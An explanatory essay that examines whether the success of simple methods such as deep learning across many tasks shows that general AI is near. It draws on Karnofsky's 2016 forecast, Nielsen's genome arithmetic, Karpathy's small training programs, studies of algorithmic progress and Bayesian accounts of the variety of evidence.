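# Inferring closeness to general intelligence from simple methods that solve many tasks

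## The argument and where it comes from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all human intellectual work at least as well as people do. Forecasters have no agreed way to measure how far off it is, so they look for indirect signs. One such sign is that a few simple techniques succeed at many tasks that have little in common. Some forecasters conclude from this that researchers have found a general method, and infer that AGI may be near because the same method, with more computing power and a few improvements, could handle the remaining tasks.

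By 2015, the AI company DeepMind had combined a neural network with reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from a reward, and had reached human-level play on a wide variety of Atari games with a single design. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Chris Olah, Dario Amodei, and Jacob Steinhardt*, notes on two interviews from that spring with three young machine-learning researchers, mentions the result. DeepMind's program worked from the screen and the score, and nobody wrote the rules of any game into it. An onlooker could reason that the program's skill at a shooting game cannot come from knowledge of shooting games, since the same design also learns pinball. The onlooker could then conclude that the design must capture something about learning to act in general, and that perhaps it only has to be larger to learn office work or physics.

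Set out as premises, the argument runs:

1. A small set of simple techniques has solved many different tasks.
2. These techniques therefore work by something general (the generality step).
3. A general method needs only more resources and a few further ideas to do the rest (the nearness step).

So AGI is near.

A reader can accept that a simple method that solves many tasks is general without accepting that general intelligence is near. Trying every possible answer in turn is about as general as a procedure gets, but on most interesting problems it would take too long to finish. "Near" is also vague without a date and a probability.

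### Methods, trained models and benchmarks

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Olah, Amodei and Steinhardt explained it with pictures. A greyscale image of 64 by 64 pixels is a list of 4,096 numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. The first layer of the network multiplies this list by a table of weights, adds a list of offsets, and then applies a simple nonlinear function, such as replacing every negative result with zero. With that function, one layer computes h = max(0, Wx + b), where x is the incoming list, W the table of weights and b the list of offsets. The next layer does the same to the new list with its own weights. In a network that reads handwritten digits, the last layer gives ten numbers, one for the probability of each digit.

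The weights and offsets are the network's parameters. Even a toy network, with a single layer of 100 units between the 4,096 pixels and the ten digits, has 410,710 of them. Training sets their values. The programmer feeds in examples with known answers and scores the network's errors with a "loss function" L. Each parameter w then moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, w ← w − η·∂L/∂w, where η scales the step. Researchers call this gradient descent. After many rounds on, say, 10,000 labelled digits, the network can usually read digits that were not among the examples.

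The method is what people write down, in this case the layout of the layers and the rule for adjusting the weights, and it fits on a page. The trained model is the network with its 410,710 learned numbers, which nobody wrote. "Simple techniques" in premise 1 refers to methods, not to trained models, which are far from simple.

A method that works on many tasks is easily confused with a trained model that can do many tasks, and the Atari result shows why the difference matters. As Open Philanthropy noted in 2016, DeepMind trained and tested a separate copy of its system on each game. Between games, the engineers changed only the number of available actions and, where a game displays one, the count of remaining lives. A single copy that could play every game would have been "an extremely impressive result", but DeepMind's broad method produced a separate, narrow model for each game. AGI is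 by definition a system with broad abilities, so a general method for making narrow systems would leave a good part of the problem unsolved.

Some candidates for a general method do not learn. Heuristic search, long the main method in game-playing programs, works through possible moves, the replies to them, and so on. The number of sequences grows too fast to follow them all. With 35 choices at each turn, for example, there are about 1.8 billion sequences six moves long. The program therefore uses a heuristic, or rule of thumb, to choose which sequences to follow. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, combined search with learning. A trained network proposed promising moves, and the search tried out alternatives.

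Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems with a scoring rule. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, was the leading benchmark for image recognition in the 2010s.

High scores on very different benchmarks are evidence for premise 1 if the technique can be stated briefly. The generality step needs evidence about how the method achieved those scores, especially whether one design handled all the tasks with little change or engineers refitted it for each one. The nearness step needs evidence about what remains to be done: how performance rises as researchers add data and computing power, which abilities the method has failed to produce, and what happened to earlier methods that also looked broad at the time. A new benchmark record is only weak evidence for the nearness step.

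### Karnofsky's version

Several people have made versions of this argument. Michael Nielsen asked whether intelligence might have a simple algorithm, and Richard Sutton and Gwern Branwen later tied the idea to growing computation. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) gave a version that shows both steps and ends with a numerical estimate. Holden Karnofsky, who led the Open Philanthropy Project at the time, was explaining why the grant-making organisation, since renamed Coefficient Giving, planned to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority.

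Karnofsky asked about "transformative AI", which differs a little from AGI. He meant AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. His more detailed definition includes AI that could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that drives such a transition, and AI that could do, at competitive cost, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016. AGI would very probably meet this definition, but so might a system that was superhuman at scientific research and poor at much else. His conclusion is therefore easier to reach than the one in the numbered argument.

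Karnofsky began by distinguishing "intellectual functions" from "underlying algorithms", which people ordinarily conflate when they talk about thinking. Intellectual functions are human activities as people usually describe them, such as studying physics or writing a memo. Underlying algorithms are the mechanical operations on raw data that carry out those activities. A person may have no access to these algorithms. Karnofsky, for example, could not state the rules by which his own brain decides, from a pattern of light, whether he knows the person in front of him. He noted that the two concepts correspond fairly well to two of the levels at which the neuroscientist David Marr analysed the mind, the computational and the algorithmic.

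The question is then how many different algorithms produce these many functions. Many of the people Karnofsky spoke to assumed that there are a lot. They saw the brain as a complicated assembly of unlike parts, and expected AI to advance through a very large number of specialised insights. On this view, a machine scientist would need fundamentally different algorithms and training procedures for reading the literature, spotting important questions, designing experiments and handling objects. Others suspected that the brain repeatedly applies a small set of algorithms, with small modifications, and that the results only look like very different abilities. If so, a few broad approaches could bring rapid progress on an extremely wide range of tasks.

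This puts the generality step as a question about the world, and Karnofsky did not claim to know the answer. He thought neuroscience and AI research were highly compatible with both pictures and with a range of positions between them. He granted that most past progress in AI had looked like the first picture, since it came from specialised approaches. But he judged that recent results from deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, had shifted the evidence towards the second.

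### The evidence from deep learning

The results he relied on came from a list by his colleague Daniel Dewey, who chose them by how impressive or surprising academic researchers had found them. In the ImageNet contest, a system makes five guesses at the label of a photograph and fails if none is right. The best team's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, compared with 5.1% for a trained human. It dropped 9.4 percentage points in 2012, when deep networks broke through; about 3 points a year had been typical. On Switchboard, a standard set of recorded telephone conversations, the transcription error rate fell from about 24% to about 16% during 2011, as deep networks replaced an older statistical technique, and to about 8% by 2015. In March 2016, AlphaGo won four of five games against the top professional Lee Sedol.

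Dewey's last item was the spread of deep learning to new kinds of task. Besides the Atari games, researchers had applied it to describing images in sentences, translating phrases, generating pictures and answering questions. Karnofsky conceded that this expansion had seldom produced performance comparable to a human's. Deep learning was powerful in vision, speech and Go, but on most of the other tasks it was applicable without yet being powerful. Premise 1 requires tasks to be *solved*, and in 2016 only some of those on the list qualified. Even the ImageNet figure needs care, since classifiers of that period did badly on images very unlike ImageNet's photographs, and Open Philanthropy warned against calling them human-level at image recognition in general.

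The 2015 interviews provide some of the better evidence for the generality step in their account of how speech recognition changed. Older systems had two specialised parts. One estimated which speech sound a fragment of audio contained, and the other, a hidden Markov model, estimated which sound was likely to come next. Around 2012 and 2013, researchers replaced the first part with a deep network and kept the second. Baidu and DeepMind then replaced the second with a neural network as well. A general technique had displaced, one after another, components that specialists had spent years refining, which is harder to dismiss as evidence than a high score.

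IBM's Watson had beaten the reigning human champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, but Dewey left it off his list because it had not impressed researchers in the same way. According to the Open Philanthropy notes, Watson combined a large number of existing question-answering systems. Although its questions could cover almost any subject, Watson's success does little to support the argument because it relied on many techniques.

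Deep learning also relied on specialised design. The networks that won at image recognition were convolutional, meaning they apply the same small set of weights at every position in the picture. This builds in the assumption that cat fur in one corner looks like cat fur in another. Olah, Amodei and Steinhardt stressed that the choice of design depends on the regularities a researcher expects in the problem. They also described making small adjustments to a network's design as more of an art than a science. "One method" therefore worked on many tasks partly because researchers used their judgement to adapt it to each one.

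They also observed that convolutional networks were more than 20 years old by 2015 and had changed mainly in size. Researchers were training much larger ones on large numbers of graphics processors, with far more computing power than anyone had in 1990. This bears on the nearness step because it gives forecasters at least one precedent for expecting an old idea to need resources more than new ideas.

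### From a general method to a date

In his version of the nearness step, Karnofsky saw "a live possibility" that further exploration of deep learning, perhaps with one to three future breakthroughs "comparable in scope and generality to deep learning", would give better-than-human performance in enough intellectual domains to produce transformative AI. Breakthroughs of that size are rare, so even one is a lot to expect. Other estimates of how many ideas are missing vary widely.

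Karnofsky based the small number on both the generality of deep learning and a list of "core open problems", kinds of reasoning that people manage and that AI researchers had not yet reproduced. Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt, later joined by three other early-career researchers, had drawn up the list over several months. Karnofsky reported that the list was not clearly long, that many of its problems might share solutions, and that extensions of deep learning might solve many of them. He added that none clearly required a large number of major breakthroughs, decades of trial and error, or further study of the brain. He contrasted this with growing meat from stem cells, where one can name several difficult steps in advance, some with unavoidable delays.

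The argument depends heavily on this inventory. Karnofsky said that he could have assigned a much lower probability had the list looked longer and more diverse. But not seeing other obstacles is good evidence that there are none only if the people looking would have noticed them, and researchers in a young field may not know what it lacks. Karnofsky acknowledged this, calling it highly possible that there were many core problems the participants had not thought of. He also said that one known problem, unsupervised learning (learning from data without labels), could prove very hard and slow everything down. Outsiders could not check the list, because it was unpublished.

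The resulting estimate was at least a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive within 20 years. Coefficient Giving's *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* gives the date as 2036. Karnofsky considered the 10% moderately robust, but he was highly confident only that a maximally thorough investigation would give at least 1%.

Expert surveys pointed roughly the same way. In the one he thought most useful, the median respondent put a 10% chance on human-level machine intelligence by 2024, and the mean answer was 2034. He gave such surveys little weight because he believed people answered them without much thought. His other objection follows from the generality step. If a few approaches are general enough to reach general intelligence, a survey average won't reflect that, because it gives the researchers working on those approaches no more weight than anyone else.

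The hedges are unusually thick. Karnofsky wrote that there was "no solid basis for estimating the likelihood" and that trying might be futile. His advisers were close friends, junior, and not a representative sample of the field. He thought there was a substantial chance that his organisation would have believed the overconfident forecasts of AI's early decades had it existed then. He expected experts to find his agnosticism about the two pictures uncontroversial. He did not expect outsiders to share his view of the open problems, which rested on private conversations and on his trust in particular people. In other words, he regarded the possibility of a few broad insights as easy to defend in public and the short distance to transformative AI as something he could not demonstrate. (Amodei and Olah went on to co-found the AI company Anthropic, where Karnofsky himself now works, according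 to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*.)

### How readers have judged it

The passage came up for review in December 2025, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, attacked Open Philanthropy's record. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), he complained that the organisation had based its funding on forecasts that put AGI too far away, citing a 2020 estimate whose median was 30 years away. He did not accept the public concession of a 10% chance by 2036 as a defence. He compared it to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship announcing a 10% chance that it will sink within the week, while others are trying to fill the lifeboats.

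Others were kinder. One commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* called the part of Karnofsky's essay with the two pictures and the "1-3" breakthroughs "pretty prescient". Another argued that Open Philanthropy had made "a great call in hindsight" by seeing a non-trivial chance of AGI within two decades, and putting real effort into that scenario, when most people thought it remote. A participant who had overseen the organisation's AI work from 2016 to 2022, evidently Karnofsky, explained that a 10–50% chance by 2036 had felt like plenty to justify urgent action. The 10% was more a threshold for a funding decision than a best guess at a date.

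The estimate of "at least 10%" is hard to grade because it is only a lower bound. It would fit almost equally well with transformative AI arriving in 2030 and with it still being absent in 2036. A commenter called titotal objected that nobody can yet call such timelines good or bad, because the event has not happened. Estimates also depend on how transformative AI is defined. Matthew Barnett used a later, stricter definition, which requires AI to speed up world economic growth tenfold, and still put his median at about 2045.

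The reasoning is easier to assess than the number, and its claim about generality has held up well. Deep learning spread across an extremely wide range of tasks, and the view that general intelligence requires many specialised insights looks much less plausible than it did in 2016. The reasoning has been less reliable on timing. The philosopher William MacAskill recalled, in the replies to Yudkowsky, that in 2017 a couple of leading safety researchers were already arguing that scaling would bring AGI within about five years. He now thinks they were broadly right about the approach but expected AGI much too soon.

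On his blog Cold Takes in 2021, Karnofsky still estimated a little more than a 10% chance by 2036 and about 50% by 2060. By the 2025 discussion, the estimate in the reply that is evidently his had risen to more than 50% by about 2031.

More recent evidence bears on the nearness step more directly than anything available in 2016. Wiblin's review *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded in July 2026, looked back at the sudden improvement in AI coding agents at the end of 2025. Sceptics had named several missing ingredients, including continual learning, the ability to keep learning on the job. As far as Wiblin could tell, researchers had made no progress on any of them, but the agents improved anyway, through more data, computing power and reinforcement learning. By mid-2026 the best models often completed software tasks that take a person 12 to 24 hours. This strongly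 supports the view that resources matter more than missing ideas. But the gains were largest on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and Wiblin considers the gap between these tasks and messy real-world work one of the biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI.

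## What makes a method simple

The "simple techniques" of premise 1 are methods, not trained models. A modern chatbot also depends on its data and on a good deal of engineering: the post-training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, the tools it can call, and the artificial environments in which it practises tasks. The data and each of these pieces of engineering can be simple or complex, so it helps to have a way to measure their complexity.

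### Description length

The description length of an object, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has a very short description because one line of code can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than the record itself. No procedure can find the shortest program in every case, but any program that prints the object sets an upper limit on its description length. The measure ignores running time. Theorists have proved that some very short programs would predict almost anything predictable if they could run forever, but such programs have little practical use.

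An object cannot be more complex than the program and data that build it. *Comments and General Discussion on “The Anatomical Problem Posed by Brain Complexity* applies this principle to brains and credits it to the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. For a neural network it reads roughly

K(trained model) ≤ K(training program) + K(data) + K(random choices),

where K is description length and the random choices include the starting values of the weights. A pseudo-random generator can supply those from a short seed. If the training program is short too, nearly all the complexity of a large trained model has to come from its data.

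In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, released *nanochat*, a program that trains a small chatbot from scratch. Its source code has 333,989 characters, or about 2.7 million bits at eight bits each. One model he trained with it has 1.9 billion parameters, or about 30 billion bits at 16 bits each, which makes the model about 11,000 times as long as the program that produced it. The training text was longer still, at 38 billion tokens (words or fragments of words), or roughly 180 billion characters.

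The engineering is harder to measure because only some of it is in the source code. That code also depends on PyTorch, a far larger software library, and on text datasets that other people assembled and cleaned.

### Nielsen's question

In *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to his online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, Michael Nielsen considered how short a description of intelligence could be. By intelligence he meant an ability that matches or exceeds human thinking. Many people find human thought so varied that they rule out a simple algorithm for it. Nielsen replied that planets, comets and stars moved in such different ways that in the sixteenth century only "a foolish optimist" would have hoped for one explanation, yet Newton's theory of gravitation later explained them all, along with the tides and the flight of projectiles on Earth. Apparent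 variety is therefore poor evidence that the underlying causes are varied. But Nielsen chose his example from the successes, and many phenomena, such as the chemistry of a living cell, still need a long explanation.

Nielsen used genetics to get a number. Human and chimpanzee DNA differ at about 125 million of some 3 billion base pairs. Each base pair is one of four letters, which takes two bits to specify, so the difference comes to 250 million bits. Nobody knows how much of it concerns the brain. Nielsen assumed half, or 125 million bits, about as much information as 25 million words of English. A full diagram of the brain's wiring, with 100 trillion connections and ten numbers to describe each, would need some 70 quadrillion bits, around half a billion times as many. The genome therefore can't list the connections. It can only specify a broad architecture and some principles for filling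 it in, which seems to be enough for a child in a reasonable environment to grow up intelligent.

The figures he used have changed a little since he wrote. His figure of about 4% agrees with the first near-complete comparison, from 2005, which *Differences between human and chimpanzee genomes and their implications in gene expression* summarises as 1.23% single-letter changes plus about 3% insertions and deletions. With complete sequences, *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (2025) found that between 12.5% and 27.3% of an ape genome does not align one-to-one with another ape genome. Some of that lies in highly repetitive regions, which compress well, so the description grows by less than one would expect from the percentages.

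Nielsen himself granted that the key to intelligence may lie mostly in what humans and chimpanzees share, so one can also leave the chimpanzee out and count the entire human genome. *Lost in translation* puts the genome at about 6 billion bits and compares it with a deliberately low estimate of 100 trillion bits for the brain's wiring, or one bit per synapse. Even at that estimate, specifying the wiring takes over 16,000 times more information than the genome could hold.

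People who accept this arithmetic draw different conclusions from it. *Comments and General Discussion* concludes that the brain must be many orders of magnitude less complex than its wiring diagram suggests. *Lost in translation* concludes that much of the brain's functional architecture cannot be the same in everybody, because the genome is too small to specify it. Both conclusions are consistent with the inequality above. The genome limits the length of the method but sets no such limit on the trained brain, which is also shaped by data (everything the person has seen, heard and done) and by accidents of growth.

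A short genome also doesn't have to contain a *general* method. In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that animals function well soon after birth because they rely heavily on innate mechanisms. A worm with 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses can inherit its wiring connection by connection. Larger brains need wiring rules instead, but those rules can also encode instincts. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues used artificial networks to study how a comparatively simple genome can produce a complex circuit that works at birth, like the one that lets a spider build a web. Nielsen's 125 million bits could hold one excellent learning rule or a great many compressed instincts, and we can't tell which is more likely from the number of bits alone.

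The count also doesn't measure how hard the program is to find, so a forecaster can't infer from a short program that the search for it will be short. Zador estimated that the search that produced these genomes took hundreds of millions of years and "countless quadrillions of individuals".

### Ferrets and the society of mind

Better evidence for a shared learning principle comes from an experiment that Mriganka Sur's team reported in 2000. They operated on newborn ferrets so that signals from the eyes went to the auditory cortex, which normally handles hearing. In an ordinary visual cortex, small slabs of neurons each respond to a particular orientation, and together they form an orderly map. As the rewired ferrets grew, their auditory cortex developed a less orderly but clearly similar map. Simple tests suggested that the ferrets could use this cortex for rudimentary vision. Nielsen called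 the result astonishing but thought it gave only limited support for common principles, because the tests covered very coarse aspects of vision.

*Against cortical reorganisation* (2023) interprets a follow-up study more strictly. In that study, the ferrets learned to respond differently to lights and sounds, and they lost the ability to respond to the lights when the experimenters destroyed the rewired cortex. Their responses to the lights therefore depended on that tissue. But the ferrets only had to detect a light, which doesn't require the orientation map. On this reading, the auditory cortex applied a generic operation, signal detection, to an unfamiliar input and did not take on a new function.

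This is a real objection to the popular claim that any piece of cortex can become any other. It is weaker against Nielsen's point, since he was looking for something like a generic operation that works on whatever signal arrives. But the finding covers only some shared processing between two sensory areas of a young ferret, which is far from explaining how a brain reads a contract or plans an experiment.

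Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, held the opposing view. His "Society of Mind" theory, developed in the 1970s and 1980s, says that intelligence results from a large number of simple but very different processes. "The trick is that there is no trick," he wrote. He pointed to the brain's hundreds of regions and nuclei, which differ in structure and often in what they do. Evolutionary psychologists also list many behaviours common to all cultures, from music to pronouns, that seem innate. Nielsen replied that different parts may still arise from common principles, as the motions of comets and planets both arise from gravity. He thought that neither Minsky nor anyone else had argued convincingly against such principles, though he had no proof of them either.

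Minsky and Nielsen may be talking partly about different things. The essay *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* distinguishes having a short description from being made of one piece. A general intelligence might consist of many narrow problem-solvers and a procedure for generating them as needed. That procedure could be short even if the resulting collection is enormous. Minsky could therefore be right about the trained model and Nielsen about the method that produces it.

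The essay leans towards Minsky's view and cites evidence from face recognition. Damage to one brain region can leave a person unable to tell faces apart but still able to recognise objects, and a much rarer condition does the reverse. Six-month-old babies distinguish monkey faces about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human ones. The essay treats this narrowing as evidence against a general algorithm. But the narrowing fits at least as well with a general learning rule that specialises in whatever it is trained on most, because the babies' experience changed over those three months while their genes stayed the same.

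### A language model in 200 lines

Nielsen admitted a "prejudice" in favour of a simple algorithm, mainly because optimists try more things. But he did not expect a *very* simple one, and doubted that anyone would ever write a program of up to a thousand lines, or find an easily described neural network, that implements artificial intelligence. He closed with a remark by the mathematician Jack Schwartz, who thought that some of the developments under debate in the 1980s might be "one hundred Nobel prizes away". Nielsen therefore hopes for the generality step but rejects the nearness step.

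Karpathy's shortest program, *microgpt*, is a fifth as long. Published in February 2026, it trains and runs a language model in 200 lines of Python without a machine-learning library. Those lines contain code to read the text, convert characters to numbers, compute gradients and update weights, as well as a small transformer (the network design behind current language models) and a loop that generates new text.

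Karpathy trained the 200-line program on 32,000 first names. Its model has 4,192 parameters and learns to predict each next character. The penalty for each prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the correct character. At the start it guesses at random among 27 symbols, so the average penalty is log 27, or about 3.3. After 1,000 steps the penalty is about 2.37, equivalent to guessing at random among about 11 characters. The model then produces names such as "kamon", "karai" and "vialan". The same code would learn the patterns in a file of city names or short poems.

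Karpathy says everything beyond these lines "is just efficiency". That is fair as a statement about the mathematics, but efficiency matters a great deal in practice. The 1,000 steps take about a minute on his laptop, or roughly three million useful operations a second by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. At that speed, the cheapest *nanochat* model, which takes four hours to train on eight modern graphics processors, would take about 400,000 years.

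Karpathy lists what else production systems add and maintains that none of it changes the core algorithm. These systems train on trillions of tokens that engineers have filtered and mixed. Their designs have extra components, and their settings have to suit the size of the model, because a mistake at full scale can waste millions of dollars. In post-training, engineers first continue training the model on curated conversations. The model then generates answers, a person or a program scores them, and training reinforces the better ones.

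*nanochat*, a small but complete program for training a chatbot, has 8,304 lines of code in 44 files. With about $100 of computing time, it produces a chatbot that scores 31.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25%, and 7.6% on a set of grade-school arithmetic problems. Andrej Karpathy, who wrote *nanochat*, compared such models to "very young children" that lack "the raw intelligence of their larger cousins" (Fortune, 2025). An $800 model trained with nearly the same code outperforms GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, but falls far short of GPT-5. Spending more on computing time improves the results much faster than adding code would.

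Whether this refutes Nielsen's doubt depends on what counts as part of the program. Neither of Karpathy's programs has produced anything close to human thinking, so strictly speaking the doubt stands. But the best systems of 2026 run on the same core loop and do a great deal of intellectual work. The written method behind them has turned out much shorter than most people would have guessed, provided their training data count as an input, as a child's upbringing did in the genome calculation. If the data are part of the program, its description is enormous. Treating the data as an input seems right for the generality step, which concerns methods. For the nearness step the data matter too, because somebody has to supply them for every remaining task.

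### Few ideas or many

A short program can contain hundreds of discoveries, one for each choice its author made. If progress in language models has needed a steady supply of new ideas, then "a few simple techniques" is a poor description of that progress, and the distance to AGI depends on how fast researchers can keep producing ideas.

The usual starting point is an estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They collected evaluations of 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's error to its size and data:

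L = A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the prediction error, N the number of parameters, D the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. The study then treated each model as larger than it was, by a factor that grew exponentially with its publication date, and did the same for its data. The best-fitting growth rates estimate how much newer ideas improved performance. The compute (the number of arithmetic operations) needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Even so, growth in compute contributed more to performance than better algorithms did. Because the formula uses publication dates to represent new ideas, it can't be used to distinguish the effect of one large idea from that of a hundred small ones. It also leaves out post-training.

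Compounded over the period, that rate makes training about 22,000 times more efficient. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the inventions responsible. They began with ablation, swapping out one component of a system and measuring how much more compute it then needs to reach the same error. Most changes gave less than a twofold gain. All the tested changes together, including the move to transformers, gave a 7.9-fold gain at small scale, though multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold. This left a factor of hundreds or thousands unexplained.

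Their explanation is that a few changes improve efficiency more at larger amounts of compute. They trained transformers and LSTMs, an older design that reads text one item at a time, at a range of sizes. The error that remains after subtracting what no model can remove falls with compute C as C^−a for LSTMs and as C^−b for transformers, with b larger than a. Switching from an LSTM trained with compute C to a transformer with the same error therefore reduces the compute needed by a factor proportional to C^(1−a/b). The measured reduction rose from 7.9-fold at an easy error threshold to 29-fold at a harder one. Later refinements of the transformer hardly changed the exponent b.

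Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at the scale of large 2023 training runs, replacing LSTMs with early transformers brought a 352-fold gain. Chinchilla scaling, the 2022 discovery that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion, brought another 3.7-fold gain over the earlier rule, which favoured size. Everything else they included comes to 2.6-fold, for a combined gain of about 3,360-fold. Because the gains multiply, their shares are measured in logarithms, and the two big changes account for 88% of the reconstructed gain. A factor of 6.5 remains between 3,360 and 22,000.

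If this is right, most of what looked like many inventions was one idea from 2017 and one correction, whose benefits grew with budgets. The measured rate of progress then depends on which model is the baseline. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, are about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers at any size. A series of ever larger ones seems to gain 63% a year in efficiency when compared with an LSTM, but nothing when compared with an ordinary transformer.

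The extrapolation is the weak point. The transformers in these experiments had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs at most 20.5 million. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho criticized an earlier version of the paper for "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". Over that range, a small error in the exponent greatly changes the multiplier. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that more careful tuning might have made the LSTMs scale better. I trust the widening gap, which they measured, much more than the extrapolated figure of 352.

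The other gap in the reconstruction is data, on which Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments. Error on a fixed text is a poor measure of data's effect, because the training dataset affects which text a model predicts well. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, scored models on multiple-choice questions instead. They chose a published training recipe and a public text collection to represent each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on combinations of the two. Over the period, better text made training 12 times more efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. They warn that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have capacity to spare, and that many recipe changes were valuable mainly because they made large training runs possible.

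Steven Byrnes makes a similar division in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He thinks that, apart from the transformer itself, improvements to the core learning algorithm have probably brought less than a tenfold gain since 2018. As a check, he considers the cost of matching GPT-2, which fell from about $43,000 in 2019 to $73 with nanochat, a factor of about 600. He suggests this might combine a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from code better fitted to the hardware, and 8 from better data. These four numbers are guesses that multiply to the right total, and Byrnes says he has no experience training language models. But a later entry in the *nanochat* records fits his emphasis on data. In March 2026, switching to a different text collection cut the time to match GPT-2 from 2.76 hours to 2.02, a larger saving than the previous two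 improvements combined.

Byrnes treats post-training, image handling and tool use separately. He has no doubt that they are important, but they give models new abilities, which he sees no sensible way to express as a saving in compute. None of the multipliers above includes them, so "88% from two changes" describes how efficiently models learn to predict text and leaves out much of what made them useful.

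The large share of improvement that comes from data can count for or against simplicity, depending on where the data come from. Much of the improvement that Patel and Han measured came from selecting better text from the same web pages, in some cases with a classifier trained to predict which text will help. Such a procedure is short to describe and works on any subject. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge describes a more laborious way to improve data. AI companies pay doctors and other specialists to write questions and worked answers, and build replicas of common websites for models to practise on. He compares this to the era of expert systems, when programmers wrote specialists' knowledge into software by hand. Millidge draws on experience rather than detailed evidence. He takes the effort involved as a reason to expect AGI later, because a system with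 the right core way of learning should not need experts to cover every skill in advance.

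## What success on many different tasks is evidence of

Millidge describes companies paying specialists in one profession after another, which raises a doubt about premise 1. A model that does well in ten professions may have one general ability, or it may have ten separate abilities that its developers paid for, and its scores would look the same either way. The generality step favours the first explanation because the tasks are so different. This step relies on a principle that philosophers of science have argued about for a century.

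### Why variety should count

The variety-of-evidence thesis holds that varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly than the same amount of similar evidence, other things being equal. *Evidence Amalgamation in the Sciences* lists John Maynard Keynes and Rudolf Carnap among its supporters. In *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, Osimani and Landes contrast independent lines of investigation with repetitions of one kind of study. If a clinical trial, a survey of patients' records and an experiment on cells all point to the same side effect, most people will find that more convincing than three similar trials.

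Paul Horwich explained the thesis in 1982 by looking at the competing hypotheses. Let G be the hypothesis that a method is general, E the evidence, and R₁, R₂ and so on the rival explanations. Bayes' theorem gives

P(G | E) = P(G)·P(E | G) / [P(G)·P(E | G) + P(R₁)·P(E | R₁) + P(R₂)·P(E | R₂) + …].

Evidence supports G by shrinking the rival hypotheses' terms in the denominator, and varied evidence shrinks more of those terms. A general learner would win at five shooting games, but so would a program that only reacts quickly to moving objects. A win at a slow puzzle game is stronger evidence for G than a win at a sixth shooting game, because a program with only fast reactions would lose the puzzle game.

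This also gives "varied" in premise 1 a usable meaning. Two tasks differ in the way that matters if some plausible narrow explanation predicts success on one and failure on the other. Different subject matter isn't enough. Atari games range from pinball to submarine warfare, but they all have a screen, a few buttons and a score, so a method that depends on those features could do well on dozens of them.

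Some philosophers thought they could prove formally that more varied evidence gives more support. Claveau and Grenier recount that this confidence weakened after Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann published a model in 2002 in which more variety sometimes gives less support. Their model allows for unreliable sources, and a simplified version shows the effect. Suppose a test has a 10% chance of being sound. A sound test passes a system exactly when the system has the ability in question, while a faulty one passes systems at random 20% of the time. If one test passes a system twice, the second pass is evidence that the test is sound, because a faulty test would pass a system twice only 4% of the time. If two different tests each pass the system once, both tests remain suspect.

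François Claveau objected in *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis* (2013) that unreliable sources are often biased rather than random. If each faulty test instead has a fixed verdict, and 20% of faulty tests pass every system, then repeating a test is useless, and passing two different tests is again stronger evidence than passing one test twice. The table gives the factor by which two passes multiply the odds that the system has the ability.

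| | Faulty tests answer at random | Faulty tests have a fixed verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Same test, twice | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| Two different tests | 2.4 | 2.4 |

AI benchmarks usually fail in the second way. If the answers have leaked into the training data, or a superficial clue gives them away, a model will pass every time anyone runs the test. So the thesis mostly holds for benchmarks, and a forecaster should prefer a new kind of benchmark to another run of an old one. But Claveau also found that exceptions return when sources can be partly independent. Benchmarks that draw on the same websites, for instance, may share a fault without being identical.

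### Five successes

How strongly five successes suggest that a method is general depends heavily on whether they are independent. Suppose the method has a prior probability of 0.1 of being general, and succeeds on any given task with probability 0.8 if it is general and 0.4 if it is not. Each independent success is twice as likely if the method is general, so it doubles the odds that it is. Five of them multiply the odds by 2⁵ = 32, from 1:9 to 32:9, which is a probability of 32/41, or about 0.78.

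"Independent" here means that, once we know whether the method is general, success on one task does not change its chances on the next. If all five tasks depend on recognising objects in photographs, so that a method that succeeds at one succeeds at all of them, five successes are no more evidence than one. The odds rise only to 2 to 9, a probability of 2/11 or about 0.18. Most real lists of tasks fall between full independence and this case. Five tasks that form two independent groups give a probability of 0.31, and three groups give 0.47.

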